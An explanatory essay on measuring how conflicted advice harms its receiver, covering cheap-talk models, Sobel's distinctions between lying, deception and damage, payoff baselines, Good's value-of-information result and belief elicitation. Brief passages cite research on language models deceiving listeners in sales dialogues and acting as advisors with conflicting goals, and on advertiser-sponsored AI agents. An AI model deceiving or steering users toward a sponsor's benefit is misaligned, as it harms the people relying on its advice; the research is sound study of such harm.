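# Measuring the harm that conflicted advice does to the person who receives it

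## The advisor, the receiver and what harm means here

Advice is conflicted when the listener's choice affects the advisor's payoff differently from the listener's own. A broker who earns a commission on one fund but not another gives conflicted advice, as does a surgeon paid per operation. The advice may still be good, but it can also leave the person who follows it with less accurate beliefs, a worse decision, or a loss that becomes the advisor's income. Economists, psychologists and, more recently, computer scientists have looked for ways to measure each of these harms.

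AI systems now give such advice on behalf of businesses. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. These agents talk with a ChatGPT user on a business's behalf after the user clicks an advertisement. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that these conversations carry a label and stay separate from what OpenAI calls ChatGPT's "independent answers". More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT by October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

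### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of laboratory experiments, describes the simplest form of the model that the theory of conflicted advice starts from. One party has private information and sends a message to a second party, who then takes an action that affects what both earn. The literature calls them the sender and the receiver, though "advisor" is a more natural word for the sender when the message is a recommendation. The state, which only the advisor knows, is the fact that the decision depends on, such as whether a used car is sound.

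The advisor loses nothing by sending the message, whether it is true or false, and the receiver cannot check it before acting. Economists call this cheap talk. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik contrasts it with verifiable disclosure, where an agent can withhold information but cannot lie. Audited accounts are close to verifiable disclosure, while "You'll love this one" is cheap talk. Most real advice falls between the two, because an advisor who lies may lose a licence or reputation, or feel guilty.

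Cheap talk has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, but it can affect payoffs through how people respond to it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, say the belief that it cannot matter is a verbal confusion caused by the name. In their example, a company called Rayco has to place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. Rayco earns 1 if a high-ability Sally gets the demanding job, 3 if a low-ability Sally gets the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. If Sally also does best in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, so she tells Rayco her ability and Rayco can believe her.

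Now suppose the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. It has to choose the job with the higher expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The demanding job has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and the undemanding job one of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so Sally gets the undemanding job even when her ability is high. Rayco hasn't been fooled, but it earns less than it would if Sally were honest, because the conflict of interest keeps it from learning her ability. We could not detect that loss by checking the conversation for false statements.

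Most conflicts are milder. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an informed sender whose preferred action differs somewhat from the receiver's. It shows that in equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other does, the sender reports only which of several ranges the state falls in. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Rayco wants to give her work that exactly matches her ability, she wants work that is 0.1 harder, and each dislikes a deviation from their preferred difficulty in proportion to its square. Then the most Sally can convey is whether her ability is below or above 0.3. Rayco gives her work of difficulty 0.15 if she says "below" and 0.65 if she says "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she wants work of difficulty 0.4, which is halfway between the two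 answers, so she has no reason to prefer either message. At any other ability, she prefers the true one. If the gap between their preferred difficulties grows to 0.25 or more, she can't convey anything about her ability.

Even this honest and fairly informative arrangement sometimes hurts Rayco. When Sally's ability is 0.32, she truthfully says "above" and gets work of difficulty 0.65, though "below" would have led to 0.15, which is closer to what Rayco wants for her. Rayco knows this will sometimes happen but is still better off on average listening to her than ignoring her. Anyone measuring harm therefore has to decide whether to report the effect of a single message or the average effect of listening.

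### A product that may be good or bad

Most of the arithmetic from here on uses a simpler example. An advisor decides whether to recommend a product to a buyer who cannot judge its quality. After subtracting the price, the product is worth +10 to the buyer if it is good and −10 if it is bad. It has a 0.4 chance of being good. The advisor earns 2 on every sale and nothing otherwise.

| | Good product | Bad product |
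|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Buyer's payoff from buying | +10 | −10 |
| Buyer's payoff from not buying | 0 | 0 |
| Advisor's payoff from a sale | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that the advisor recommends it | 1 | q |

The last row is the advisor's strategy, the rule for choosing a message in each state. This advisor recommends every good product and recommends a bad one with probability q. At q = 0, the recommendations are perfectly reliable. At q = 1, the advisor recommends everything, so a recommendation is as uninformative as Sally's claim to high ability. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026), a study of persuasion in economic games played in natural language, has the same structure. Every high-quality unit carries a recommendation, and so does a fraction q of the low-quality ones.

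An advisor who earns 2 on any sale has no good theoretical reason to stop short of q = 1 in a single encounter where lying has no downside. In practice, the buyer may come back, a regulator may check, or the advisor may dislike lying. The example treats q as a fact about how this advisor behaves, without explaining it. An investigator could estimate q from a large enough record of products and recommendations.

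Before hearing the recommendation, the buyer has a prior probability of 0.4 that the product is good. After hearing it, the buyer should hold a different probability, called the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is the share of cases in which the product is good, out of all the cases in which the buyer receives this message.

Take 100 products and let q be 0.5. Forty are good, and the advisor recommends all of them. Sixty are bad, and the advisor recommends thirty. The buyer therefore hears seventy recommendations, of which forty are for good products. In symbols,

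P(good | recommended) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q) = 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.571 when q = 0.5.

So the recommendation should raise the buyer's belief from 0.4 to 0.571. It is evidence, but much weaker than its wording suggests. The buyer also needs q, because a Bayesian posterior can't be computed without assumptions about the advisor's strategy. A buyer who is mistaken about q can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still get the wrong posterior.

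### Why measure at the receiver

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying, deception and damage, which ordinary speech runs together. The distinction shows why counting the false statements in advice is not enough to measure its harm. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false in its accepted meaning, whatever its effect on the receiver. A message deceives if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than some other message the speaker could have sent. It does damage if another available message would have led the receiver to a higher payoff.

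Lying and deception can each occur without the other. If every seller inflates every claim and every buyer discounts accordingly, the claims are lies that deceive nobody. This is usually called puffery, and Sobel gives overstated letters of recommendation as another example. A fund manager, by contrast, can mislead a customer by saying truthfully that a fund beat the market last year and leaving out the nine years in which it did not. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016), in *Artful Paltering*, call this active use of true statements to create a false impression paltering, and across two pilot studies and six experiments they found it to be common in negotiation. If the concern is what happens to the customer, a fact-checker would get both cases wrong, failing the sellers, who deceive nobody, and passing the fund manager, who does deceive.

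A rational receiver can be deceived in a particular case, even though they are not deceived on average. In the product example, suppose the advisor recommends a bad product to a buyer who knows that q is 0.5. The buyer concludes that the product is good with probability 0.571, which is the right belief given what a buyer can know, but the true value is 0. Sobel counts this as deception because withholding the recommendation would have left the buyer closer to the truth, and he works through a two-state game of this form.

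Sobel also considers measuring from the prior, so that a message deceives only if it leaves the receiver worse informed than before. He sees two shortcomings in this definition. A message can count as deceptive even when the receiver would have reached the same mistaken belief whatever the advisor said, and an advisor may have no message that avoids deceiving. The choice of baseline also matters in practice when disclosure is partial. An advisor who shares a little useful information and withholds the rest appears helpful compared with the prior but harmful compared with full disclosure. The same problem arises with payoffs, because losses must also be measured against a baseline.

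Some evidence suggests that people, too, judge deception by where the listener's beliefs end up. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had 20 annotators rate the deceptiveness of 60 dialogues between language models, including some in which a seller talks a buyer into viewing a house. They then compared the ratings with several automatic measures. The ratings had a correlation of 0.609 with a count of false statements, 0.738 with the size of the change in the listener's beliefs regardless of direction, and 0.788 with how much further from the facts those beliefs were at the end than at the start. This gives some support to measuring deception by its effect on the listener, but another language model supplied the listener's beliefs, and the annotators rated how deceptive a dialogue seemed, not how much harm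 it did.

The text of the advice is still relevant. A lie that a wary buyer sees through does that buyer no harm, but it is evidence about the advisor, and the next buyer may be less wary. Text is also much easier to collect than data on beliefs or outcomes. However, an investigator cannot tell from the text how much harm the advice did.

### Three measures and an open question

A study can measure three things about the receiver. The first is belief, measured as the gap between the receiver's probability and the probability that the evidence supports. The second is the decision, measured by comparing what the receiver earned with what they would have earned under a named alternative, such as knowing the state or having no advice. The third is the transfer, which is the part of the receiver's loss that the advisor, or whoever the advisor works for, gains.

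The error in a buyer's belief, the buyer's loss and the advisor's gain are separate quantities, and one can be large while another is zero. If a false recommendation raises a buyer's belief that a product is good from 0.1 to 0.3, the belief is less accurate, but the buyer still declines to buy and loses nothing. A buyer who does take a bad product loses 10, while the advisor gains only 2. The other 8 may have gone to the manufacturer, or to nobody if the product is useless. Measuring the harm by the advisor's commission alone would understate it by a factor of five.

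None of the three measures shows who or what caused the loss. Suppose again that the product is bad and q = 0.5, and that the recommendation makes the buyer certain the product is good. The buyer's belief is then 1, while the truth is 0. A buyer who knew the advisor's habits and reasoned perfectly would still have believed the product was good with probability 0.571, so that much of the error comes from the message. The remaining 0.429 comes from taking the advisor at their word. Whether that counts as credulity depends on whether the buyer could have known better, since nobody can discount for a q they cannot learn. The advisor may also be partly responsible for this second part, especially if they pick out trusting customers.

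Ordinary habits of listening make the question harder. Farrell and Rabin observe that people start with the usual meaning of what they hear and then ask something like "Why would she want me to think that?" They add that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory predicts. Trust that serves someone well among friends and colleagues may then harm them when an advisor earns a commission.

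The US Federal Trade Commission decides whether a business practice is deceptive by asking whether it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and whether it has a material effect. But as Sobel points out, "reasonable" could describe a consumer who takes claims literally or one who discounts them as a perfect Bayesian would, and the same sales pitch can deceive the first and leave the second unharmed.

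## Choosing what to compare the receiver's outcome with

A buyer who follows every recommendation from an advisor with q = 0.5 earns 1 per product on average. Whether the advice harmed the buyer depends on what we compare this with. A buyer who always knew which products were good would earn 4, and a buyer with no advisor would earn nothing, so the advice left this buyer either 3 worse off or 1 better off. Five comparisons are in common use, and they suit different purposes.

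### Full information and honest advice

The full-information payoff is what the receiver would earn on average if they knew the state before deciding. An informed buyer takes the good products and leaves the bad ones, earning an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Nobody can do better, so this payoff is a convenient fixed ceiling for comparing advisors who face the same decision. It is a harsh standard for judging a single advisor, because it counts losses from facts that nobody knew.

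A fairer standard for the advisor is what the receiver would earn from honest advice, that is, if the advisor truthfully reported what they knew and the receiver made good use of it. In the product example this is also 4, because the advisor knows the quality of every product. Suppose instead that the advisor relies on a test that is right for 80% of good products and 80% of bad ones. Of 100 products, 32 good ones and 12 bad ones pass the test. An honest advisor recommends those 44, and a buyer who follows the advice earns (320 − 120) / 100 = 2 per product.

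A conflicted advisor with the same test might also recommend a quarter of the products that fail it. This adds 2 good products and 12 bad ones, and the buyer's average payoff falls to 1. The buyer earned the same from the advisor with q = 0.5, so the loss relative to full information is 3 in both cases. Dishonesty accounts for all of that loss with the q = 0.5 advisor, who knew the truth, but for only 1 here, where the imperfect test accounts for the other 2.

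Honest advice is the natural comparison for a court or regulator deciding what an advisor should be held responsible for, but it is hard to apply because it requires evidence of what the advisor knew at the time.

### No advice and the best use of the messages

The no-advice payoff is the most the receiver could earn on average using only the prior. Buying every product would pay 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so the best uninformed choice is to buy nothing and earn 0. This comparison suits someone deciding whether to consult the advisor. It is a lenient standard, since even a little disclosure is enough to meet it.

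The best-response payoff is the most a receiver who knows the advisor's strategy could earn on average from the advisor's actual messages. A buyer who follows every recommendation earns an average of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6q × 10 = 4 − 6q. This is positive when q is below two thirds. When q is higher, the buyer does better by ignoring the advisor. At q = 0.9, for example, a recommended product has only a 0.4 / 0.94 = 0.426 chance of being good, and following the advice loses 1.4 on average.

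| Buyer's average payoff per product | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No advice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best response to the messages | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Following every recommendation | 4 | 1 | −1.4 |

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, formally define the no-advice and best-response payoffs to evaluate explanations of AI predictions. They call the difference between these payoffs the value of information, which here is 1 at q = 0.5 and 0 at q = 0.9. No person or machine with the same information can beat the best-response payoff on average, but a buyer who has already tried the product at a friend's house has more information and might beat it. Both payoffs should therefore allow for whatever the receiver knew beforehand. When researchers cannot observe that knowledge, Guo and colleagues suggest using people's unaided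 decisions as a stand-in.

Experiments often compare people who receive advice with a control group that receives none. The control group's earnings may be lower than the no-advice payoff if people choose badly on their own. Suppose that buyers without an advisor buy everything and lose 2 per product, while buyers who follow the advisor with q = 0.9 lose 1.4. The comparison would show a gain of 0.6 from the advice, although the advised buyers would have done better to ignore it and buy nothing.

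Something like this may happen in practice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting words at random raised their accuracy by 7 percentage points compared with no highlighting, although random highlights carry no information about the review. Judging whether participants should have listened to the advice requires the no-advice payoff, because a control group shows only what the advice changed for them.

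### The most informative equilibrium

Theorists often compare outcomes with what the receiver would earn in equilibrium. In the product example, that is 0. The advisor earns 2 from any sale, so they would always send whichever message sells most often. In equilibrium, every message the advisor uses must therefore sell equally often, so the buyer's purchases are unrelated to quality. Such purchases would lose the buyer 2 each on average, so the buyer makes none. By this standard, an advisor with q = 0.5 looks generous.

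The equilibrium is more favourable to the receiver when the conflict is milder, as with Rayco and Sally, who wants work 0.1 harder than Rayco wants to give her. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give a formula for the receiver's average squared error in this kind of game. If the two sides' preferred actions differ by b and the sender uses j different messages, the error is

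1 / (12j²) + (j² − 1)b² / 3.

An equilibrium with j messages exists only if b is less than 1 / (2j(j − 1)), which is 0.25 for two messages and 0.083 for three. With b = 0.1, Sally can use at most two messages, which gives Rayco an average squared error of 0.031. That error would be 0.083 with no advice and 0 with complete honesty.

Sally's average squared error is always Rayco's plus b², so she also prefers the equilibrium with more messages. She would do even better if she could commit to complete honesty, since her error would fall from 0.041 to 0.01. Sobel points out that in a broad class of these games the ability to lie leaves both sides worse off on average. But without a commitment, Sally would exaggerate if Rayco believed whatever number she gave, so complete honesty is not an equilibrium.

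These games also have an equilibrium, called babbling, in which the sender says nothing useful and the receiver ignores the message. Jain and Roy assume that people play the most informative equilibrium because both sides prefer it, but they acknowledge that the theory doesn't rule out babbling. "The equilibrium payoff" is therefore ambiguous unless the investigator specifies which equilibrium.

Advisors also don't always behave as the equilibrium predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a job like Sally's. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent one message, with the goal of getting the receiver to choose a number higher by b. The models mostly reported the true number plus b. One model often broke the required format, but the other seven models' messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information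 as the most informative equilibrium allows.

For b = 0.12, the receiver's average squared error would be as follows:

| How the receiver decides | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.0833 |
| Most informative equilibrium | 0.0352 |
| Takes "true number plus 0.12" at face value | at most 0.0144 |
| Subtracts 0.12 from the message | 0 |

A receiver who naively believed the inflated number would thus do better than a perfectly rational receiver in equilibrium, but worse than with honest advice. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages as the receiver, not a naive receiver, so their results approximate the best-response payoff rather than what a person would earn.

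Comparing the receiver's outcome with the most informative equilibrium is useful for testing whether people or models behave as the theory predicts. But it is a poor way to measure harm, because it leaves out any loss the receiver would suffer when both players are fully strategic.

### Why a receiver who knows the advisor cannot lose on average

In the product example, the best-response payoff is never below the no-advice payoff. The same is true for any decision and any advisor. Philosophers usually credit this result to I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The proof has three steps:

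1. Without advice, the receiver takes the action that pays best on the prior. Call this the default. For the buyer, it is not buying.
2. After hearing a message, the receiver works out the posterior and takes the action that pays best given that posterior. The default is still available, so across all the cases in which this message arrives, the chosen action pays at least as much on average as the default.
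3. Now average over all the messages, weighting each by how often it arrives. The chosen actions average out to the best-response payoff. The default averages out to the no-advice payoff, because the cases for each message, put together, are simply all the cases.

Let u(a, s) be the payoff from action a in state s, let a₀ be the default, and let a(m) be the action chosen after message m. Step 2 gives E[u(a(m), s) | m] ≥ E[u(a₀, s) | m] for every m, and averaging over m gives E[u(a(m), s)] ≥ E[u(a₀, s)]. The two sides are equal when the default remains a best choice after every message, as it does at q = 0.9.

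The proof doesn't depend on the advisor's motives. Even an advisor who wanted to harm the receiver could not do so on average if the receiver knew the advisor's strategy and responded optimally.

So a receiver whose average earnings fall below the no-advice payoff has either responded badly to the messages or misjudged the advisor. A buyer who loses 1.4 per product at q = 0.9 may believe that q is 0.5 and reason correctly from that belief, or may know the true q and fail to take it into account. We can't tell which from the loss alone. The buyer's mistake also doesn't excuse the advisor, who may have encouraged it.

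Excessive scepticism cannot leave a receiver with a lower expected payoff than they would get without advice. Suppose that a receiver moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior, and that this is enough to make them switch from the default to another action. The default was at least as good as the new action at the prior, and the new action is at least as good as the default at the partly adjusted belief. The difference between the two actions' expected payoffs is linear in beliefs, so the new action must also be at least as good at the correct posterior, and the sceptic is right to switch. A receiver who falls below the no-advice payoff must therefore have moved too far, moved in the wrong direction, or started from the wrong prior.

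This protection applies only when the comparison is with no advice. A sceptic might still do worse with a more informative advisor than with a less informative one. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that, within a broad class of rules for revising beliefs, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information is never worse in any decision and is strictly better in some.

### When the guarantee fails

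The result needs several conditions, and an investigator should check them before blaming the receiver's response.

The no-advice payoff of 0 assumes that the receiver has the right prior. Suppose a buyer believes 70% of products are good when the true figure is 40%. Without advice, they would buy everything and lose 2 per product. If they follow the advisor with q = 0.9, they lose 1.4 per product. This is worse than the no-advice payoff of 0, but the advice has helped them because they would otherwise have lost 2.

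The receiver must also be free to ignore the advice, unlike an employee whose manager told them to follow the consultant's plan, and listening must cost nothing. If the advisor with q = 0.5 charges a fee of 1.5 per product, a buyer who responds perfectly still ends up 0.5 worse off.

Knowing the advisor's strategy is also a demanding condition. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, note that the standard theory applies to people who know how the signals they receive are generated. A buyer may be able to say only that q is between 0.3 and 0.9. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not hold for people whose beliefs are imprecise in this way, at least under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

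Finally, the proof holds everything except the receiver's action fixed. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the result requires that the receiver's choice does not affect the state, and it can fail in games where the choice does. Information can also be harmful if it changes what the advisor is willing to say. In Jain and Roy's main example, a manufacturer commissions a study of future demand but also relies on a regional manager's reports about local conditions. If the study is optimistic, the manager wants to expand by more than headquarters does, and her reports become less credible. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) confirms that gathering facts before hearing from an advisor can leave the receiver strictly worse off. Headquarters could lose part of the value of the manager's advice this way, but it would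 still do at least as well by listening to her as by ignoring her.

### Harm in a single case

A receiver who does well on average can still lose in particular cases. At q = 0.5, the advisor recommends 30 bad products in every 100, and a buyer who responds optimally loses 10 on each of them. Over ten products, such a buyer has a 28% chance of a net loss, so a short losing record is weak evidence that a buyer responded badly.

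We can assess a single message using Sobel's definition of damage. A message is damaging if another available message would have led the receiver to a higher payoff, holding fixed the state and how the receiver responds to each message. For example, if an advisor recommends a bad product to a buyer who buys only what the advisor recommends, the buyer's payoff is a loss of 10. Without the recommendation, the payoff would have been 0, so the recommendation is damaging. To establish this in practice, an investigator has to know how the receiver would have responded to a message they never heard.

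*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) instead counts a speaker as deceptive if the listener would have earned more by acting on their prior beliefs, without any interaction. This definition gives the same result as Sobel's for the bad product, but a different one for an advisor who keeps quiet about a good product because a rival sells it. The buyer earns 0, just as they would have without an advisor, so the silence does not count as deceptive. It is damaging under Sobel's definition, because a recommendation would have earned the buyer 10.

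Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate how deceptive various interactions were. In a house-selling scenario, the ratings correlated at 0.34 with the listener's loss of payoff and at 0.67 with the harm to the listener's beliefs. The correlations were weaker in two other scenarios, but the one with harm to beliefs was again stronger. How deceptive a speaker seems is therefore not a good guide to how much the listener lost.

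Damaging messages can occur even when the receiver is right to listen. If Sally's ability is 0.32, for example, "below" would have served Rayco better than her truthful "above". The same is true at any ability between 0.3 and 0.4, so it happens one time in ten. Rayco can't prevent it by responding differently to "above", because everyone with an ability between 0.3 and 1 gives that answer, and a difficulty of 0.65 is the best choice for the group as a whole. Rayco could avoid all damage by ignoring Sally and setting the difficulty at 0.5, but this would raise its average squared error from 0.031 to 0.083. As Sobel observes, a receiver can benefit from an arrangement that allows damaging messages.

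Conversely, an advisor can do a lot of harm without sending any damaging messages. A buyer who knows that q is 0.9 buys nothing, whatever the advisor says. No other message would have changed the outcome, so the count of damaging messages is zero. Yet the buyer earns 4 less per product than they would with honest advice, compared with 3 less at q = 0.5. The extra harm comes from the advisor's general unreliability, which makes even the true recommendations worthless.

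### When a deceptive message must do damage

Sobel also judges whether a message is deceptive by comparing it with another message the sender could have sent, but compares how accurate the receiver's beliefs would be after each. Whether a deceptive message also lowers the receiver's payoff depends on the decision the receiver faces.

Deception and damage are most closely connected when there are two states, because the receiver's belief is then a single number that can only move towards the truth or away from it. Sobel's results imply that, in this case, a deceptive message must do damage if the receiver responds optimally and the more accurate message would have led to a different action. When an advisor with q = 0.5 recommends a bad product, the buyer's belief that it is good is 0.571 instead of 0, and they buy it. With q = 0.9, the belief is 0.426 instead of 0, and a buyer who knows q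 still declines, so they are deceived but not damaged.

With three or more states, a deceptive message can even help the receiver. Suppose that a product may be excellent, fair or poor, and that buying it yields 10, −5 or −20. The product is fair. One available message would leave the buyer thinking that it is equally likely to be excellent or fair, which gives buying an expected payoff of 2.5. The buyer would buy it and lose 5. The advisor instead hints falsely at a serious defect, which leaves the buyer with probabilities of 0.4 for excellent, 0.4 for fair and 0.2 for poor. The buyer now gives the truth a lower probability, but the expected payoff from buying is −2, so they decline and lose nothing.

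Sobel offers two ways to rule out such cases. One is to require a stronger form of deception, in which the more accurate message would have raised the probability of the true state and lowered the probabilities of all the others in the same proportion. A message that is deceptive in this sense and changes what the receiver does is damaging whatever the payoffs are. The false hint does not qualify, because the more accurate message would have ruled out "poor" and raised the probability of "excellent".

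The other way is to restrict the decision. If every state has its own right action and every wrong action is worth nothing to the receiver, then for any deceptive message, some other message would have served the receiver at least as well. A doctor choosing among treatments that each cure exactly one disease faces roughly this kind of decision. The first condition fails for the buyer, because declining is the right choice for both a fair product and a poor one.

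Sobel also shows that when the two sides have identical interests, no message sent in equilibrium is damaging, because the sender would have preferred to send any message that left the receiver better off. Outside equilibrium, a well-meaning advisor can still send a damaging message by misjudging how the receiver will interpret it.

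## Eliciting beliefs and comparing them with a Bayesian posterior

To measure what a message does to someone's beliefs, an investigator has to know what they believed before and after hearing it. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Before the message, ask the receiver for the probability that the product is good.
2. Deliver the message and ask again.
3. Pay the receiver according to how accurate the answers turn out to be.
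4. Work out the Bayesian posterior from the prior, the message and the advisor's strategy.
5. Subtract this posterior from the receiver's second answer.

The resulting gap is positive if the receiver is too confident that the product is good and negative if they are not confident enough.

Suppose a buyer reports a belief of 0.4 before a recommendation and 0.8 after it. At q = 0.5, the posterior is 0.571. The recommendation therefore justified 0.171 of the 0.4 rise, and the gap of +0.229 is excess. A shift in the direction the advisor wants is not harmful in itself, since a buyer who moved from 0.4 to 0.55 would end up closer to the posterior than they began.

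The fourth step requires a choice of prior. Suppose another buyer starts at 0.7, although only 40% of products are good, and also ends at 0.8. The correct posterior from a prior of 0.7 is 0.824, so this buyer responded to the recommendation almost perfectly. Their final belief is still 0.229 above the posterior computed from the true 40%, because they were too optimistic before the advisor spoke. To measure how well people use advice, an investigator should compute the posterior from each person's own prior. The true frequency is the right prior for measuring how accurate their final beliefs are.

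Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average signed gap. If one buyer's belief is 0.2 too high and another's is 0.2 too low, the average is zero although both are wrong. Reporting the average absolute gap as well avoids this problem.

### Paying for an honest answer

People may answer carelessly when nothing depends on what they say, so experimenters often pay for accuracy. But a badly chosen payment formula can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a buyer who answers p receives p dollars if the product is good and 1 − p dollars if it is bad. A buyer who believes the probability that it is good is 0.571 then earns most on average by answering 1. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people maximise their expected payment by reporting what they believe.

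The best-known example is the quadratic scoring rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The experimenter deducts a penalty of (1 − p)² if the product is good and p² if it is bad. For someone who believes the probability is π, the expected penalty is

π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = π(1 − π) + (p − π)².

The answer affects only the last term, which is smallest when p = π.

This works for people who care only about their average payment. Suppose the payment is $8 × (1 − penalty) and someone believes the probability that the product is good is 0.8. An honest answer pays $7.68 if the product is good and $2.88 if it is bad, while answering 0.7 pays $7.28 or $4.08. A cautious person may prefer to answer 0.7, because it lowers the average payment by only 8 cents and makes the payment much less risky.

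Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, remove the effect of caution by paying respondents in chances of winning a fixed prize. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the respondent wins if their penalty is below that number. A penalty of 0.04 gives a 96% chance of winning. Since there are only two outcomes, anyone who wants the prize should maximise their chance of getting it, however they feel about risk. In an experiment with 153 students in Japan, they found that reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under the quadratic one. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same result when each participant faced only one of the two rules.

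Later evidence is less favourable. This is what the binarized rule offers someone who believes the probability is 0.8:

| Answer | Chance of prize if good | Chance of prize if bad | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Misreporting a belief by 0.1 lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point, and an answer nearer the middle gives a much better chance if the unlikely outcome occurs. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether this tempts people to misreport. They told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that probability. Any other answer was therefore a misreport. Among students who saw the detailed chances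 of winning, 41.5% of answers were wrong, compared with 21.7% among those told only that honest answers gave them the best chance.

The details also pulled answers towards 0.5. When the true probability was not 0.5, 28.3% of the answers from students who saw the details lay between the truth and 0.5 (or at 0.5 itself), compared with 5.8% of those from the other students. A calculator that showed the overall chance of winning removed this pull, but misreports remained more common than among students who saw no details. When students updated their beliefs after seeing balls drawn from the urn, the details again made answers of exactly 0.5 more common.

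Such a pull would hide misplaced trust. Suppose our buyer's belief rose from 0.4 to 0.8, but the buyer reported 0.45 and 0.7. The recommendation would appear to have multiplied the buyer's odds by 2.9, when it actually multiplied them by 6.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, conclude from a review of experiments that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports. A sensible response is to tell people that honesty maximises their chance of the prize and offer the formula afterwards. Another is not to pay them at all. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule and another paid method required more mental effort than a plain unpaid question. A summary of their work, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, reports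 that the plain question may be at least as accurate.

Beliefs are harder to elicit from someone who has already bought the product. Hossain and Okui note that no scoring rule works if the respondent has a stake in the event and the experimenter cannot observe that stake. A buyer loses money if the product is bad, so the prize may matter more to them in that case. If it does, they have a reason to understate their belief that the product is good. An experimenter can reduce this problem by randomly choosing either the reported belief or the purchase to count for payment, but not both.

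The quadratic penalty is also useful for comparing groups of receivers, whether or not anyone is paid by it. With q = 0.5, and assuming that every advised buyer correctly treats an unrecommended product as bad, the average results are as follows:

| Buyer | Belief after a recommendation | Average penalty | Average payoff per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 0.240 | 0 |
| Bayesian | 0.571 | 0.171 | 1 |
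| Trusts too much | 0.8 | 0.208 | 1 |
| Believes every recommendation | 1 | 0.300 | 1 |

The buyer who believes every recommendation has less accurate beliefs than a buyer without advice, but earns more. The buyer whose belief moves to 0.8 has a substantial gap between that belief and the Bayesian posterior, but is still better informed than before.

### The effect of asking twice

Asking people for a probability before they receive the message may affect the probability they give afterwards. Someone who has just said 0.4 may stay close to that number to seem consistent, which psychologists call anchoring. They may also take the second question as a hint that they should change their mind.

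An investigator can check whether the first question affects the second answer by asking a randomly chosen group only once, after the message. If their answers match the second answers of people who were asked twice, the first question probably had little effect. Another group should answer twice with no message in between, because people sometimes revise a first guess after thinking longer. If that group moves from 0.40 to 0.43 on average while the advised group moves from 0.40 to 0.80, the advice accounts for a rise of 0.37.

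The group without a message cannot replace the group asked once, because anchoring may make people respond less to advice, and researchers cannot detect that in a group that receives none. These comparisons also correct only the average, since nobody can observe what a particular person would have answered under the other arrangement.

### Too much weight on the message or the wrong view of the advisor

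The buyer who moves from 0.4 to 0.8 has made an error, which is easier to analyse using odds. The odds that a product is good are the probability that it is good divided by the probability that it is bad. The buyer's odds rose from 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667 to 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, a sixfold increase.

Under Bayes' rule, a message multiplies the odds that a product is good by the message's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the advisor sends it for a good product than for a bad one. This advisor recommends all the good products and half the bad ones, so a recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2, but the buyer responded as if it were 6.

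Economists often summarise such responses with a regression that goes back to a 1980 paper by David Grether:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio.

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a = 1 and b = 1. If b is above 1, they put too much weight on the message, and if it is below 1, too little. If a is below 1, they give their prior too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. If our buyer weights the prior correctly, b = log 6 / log 2, or about 2.6.

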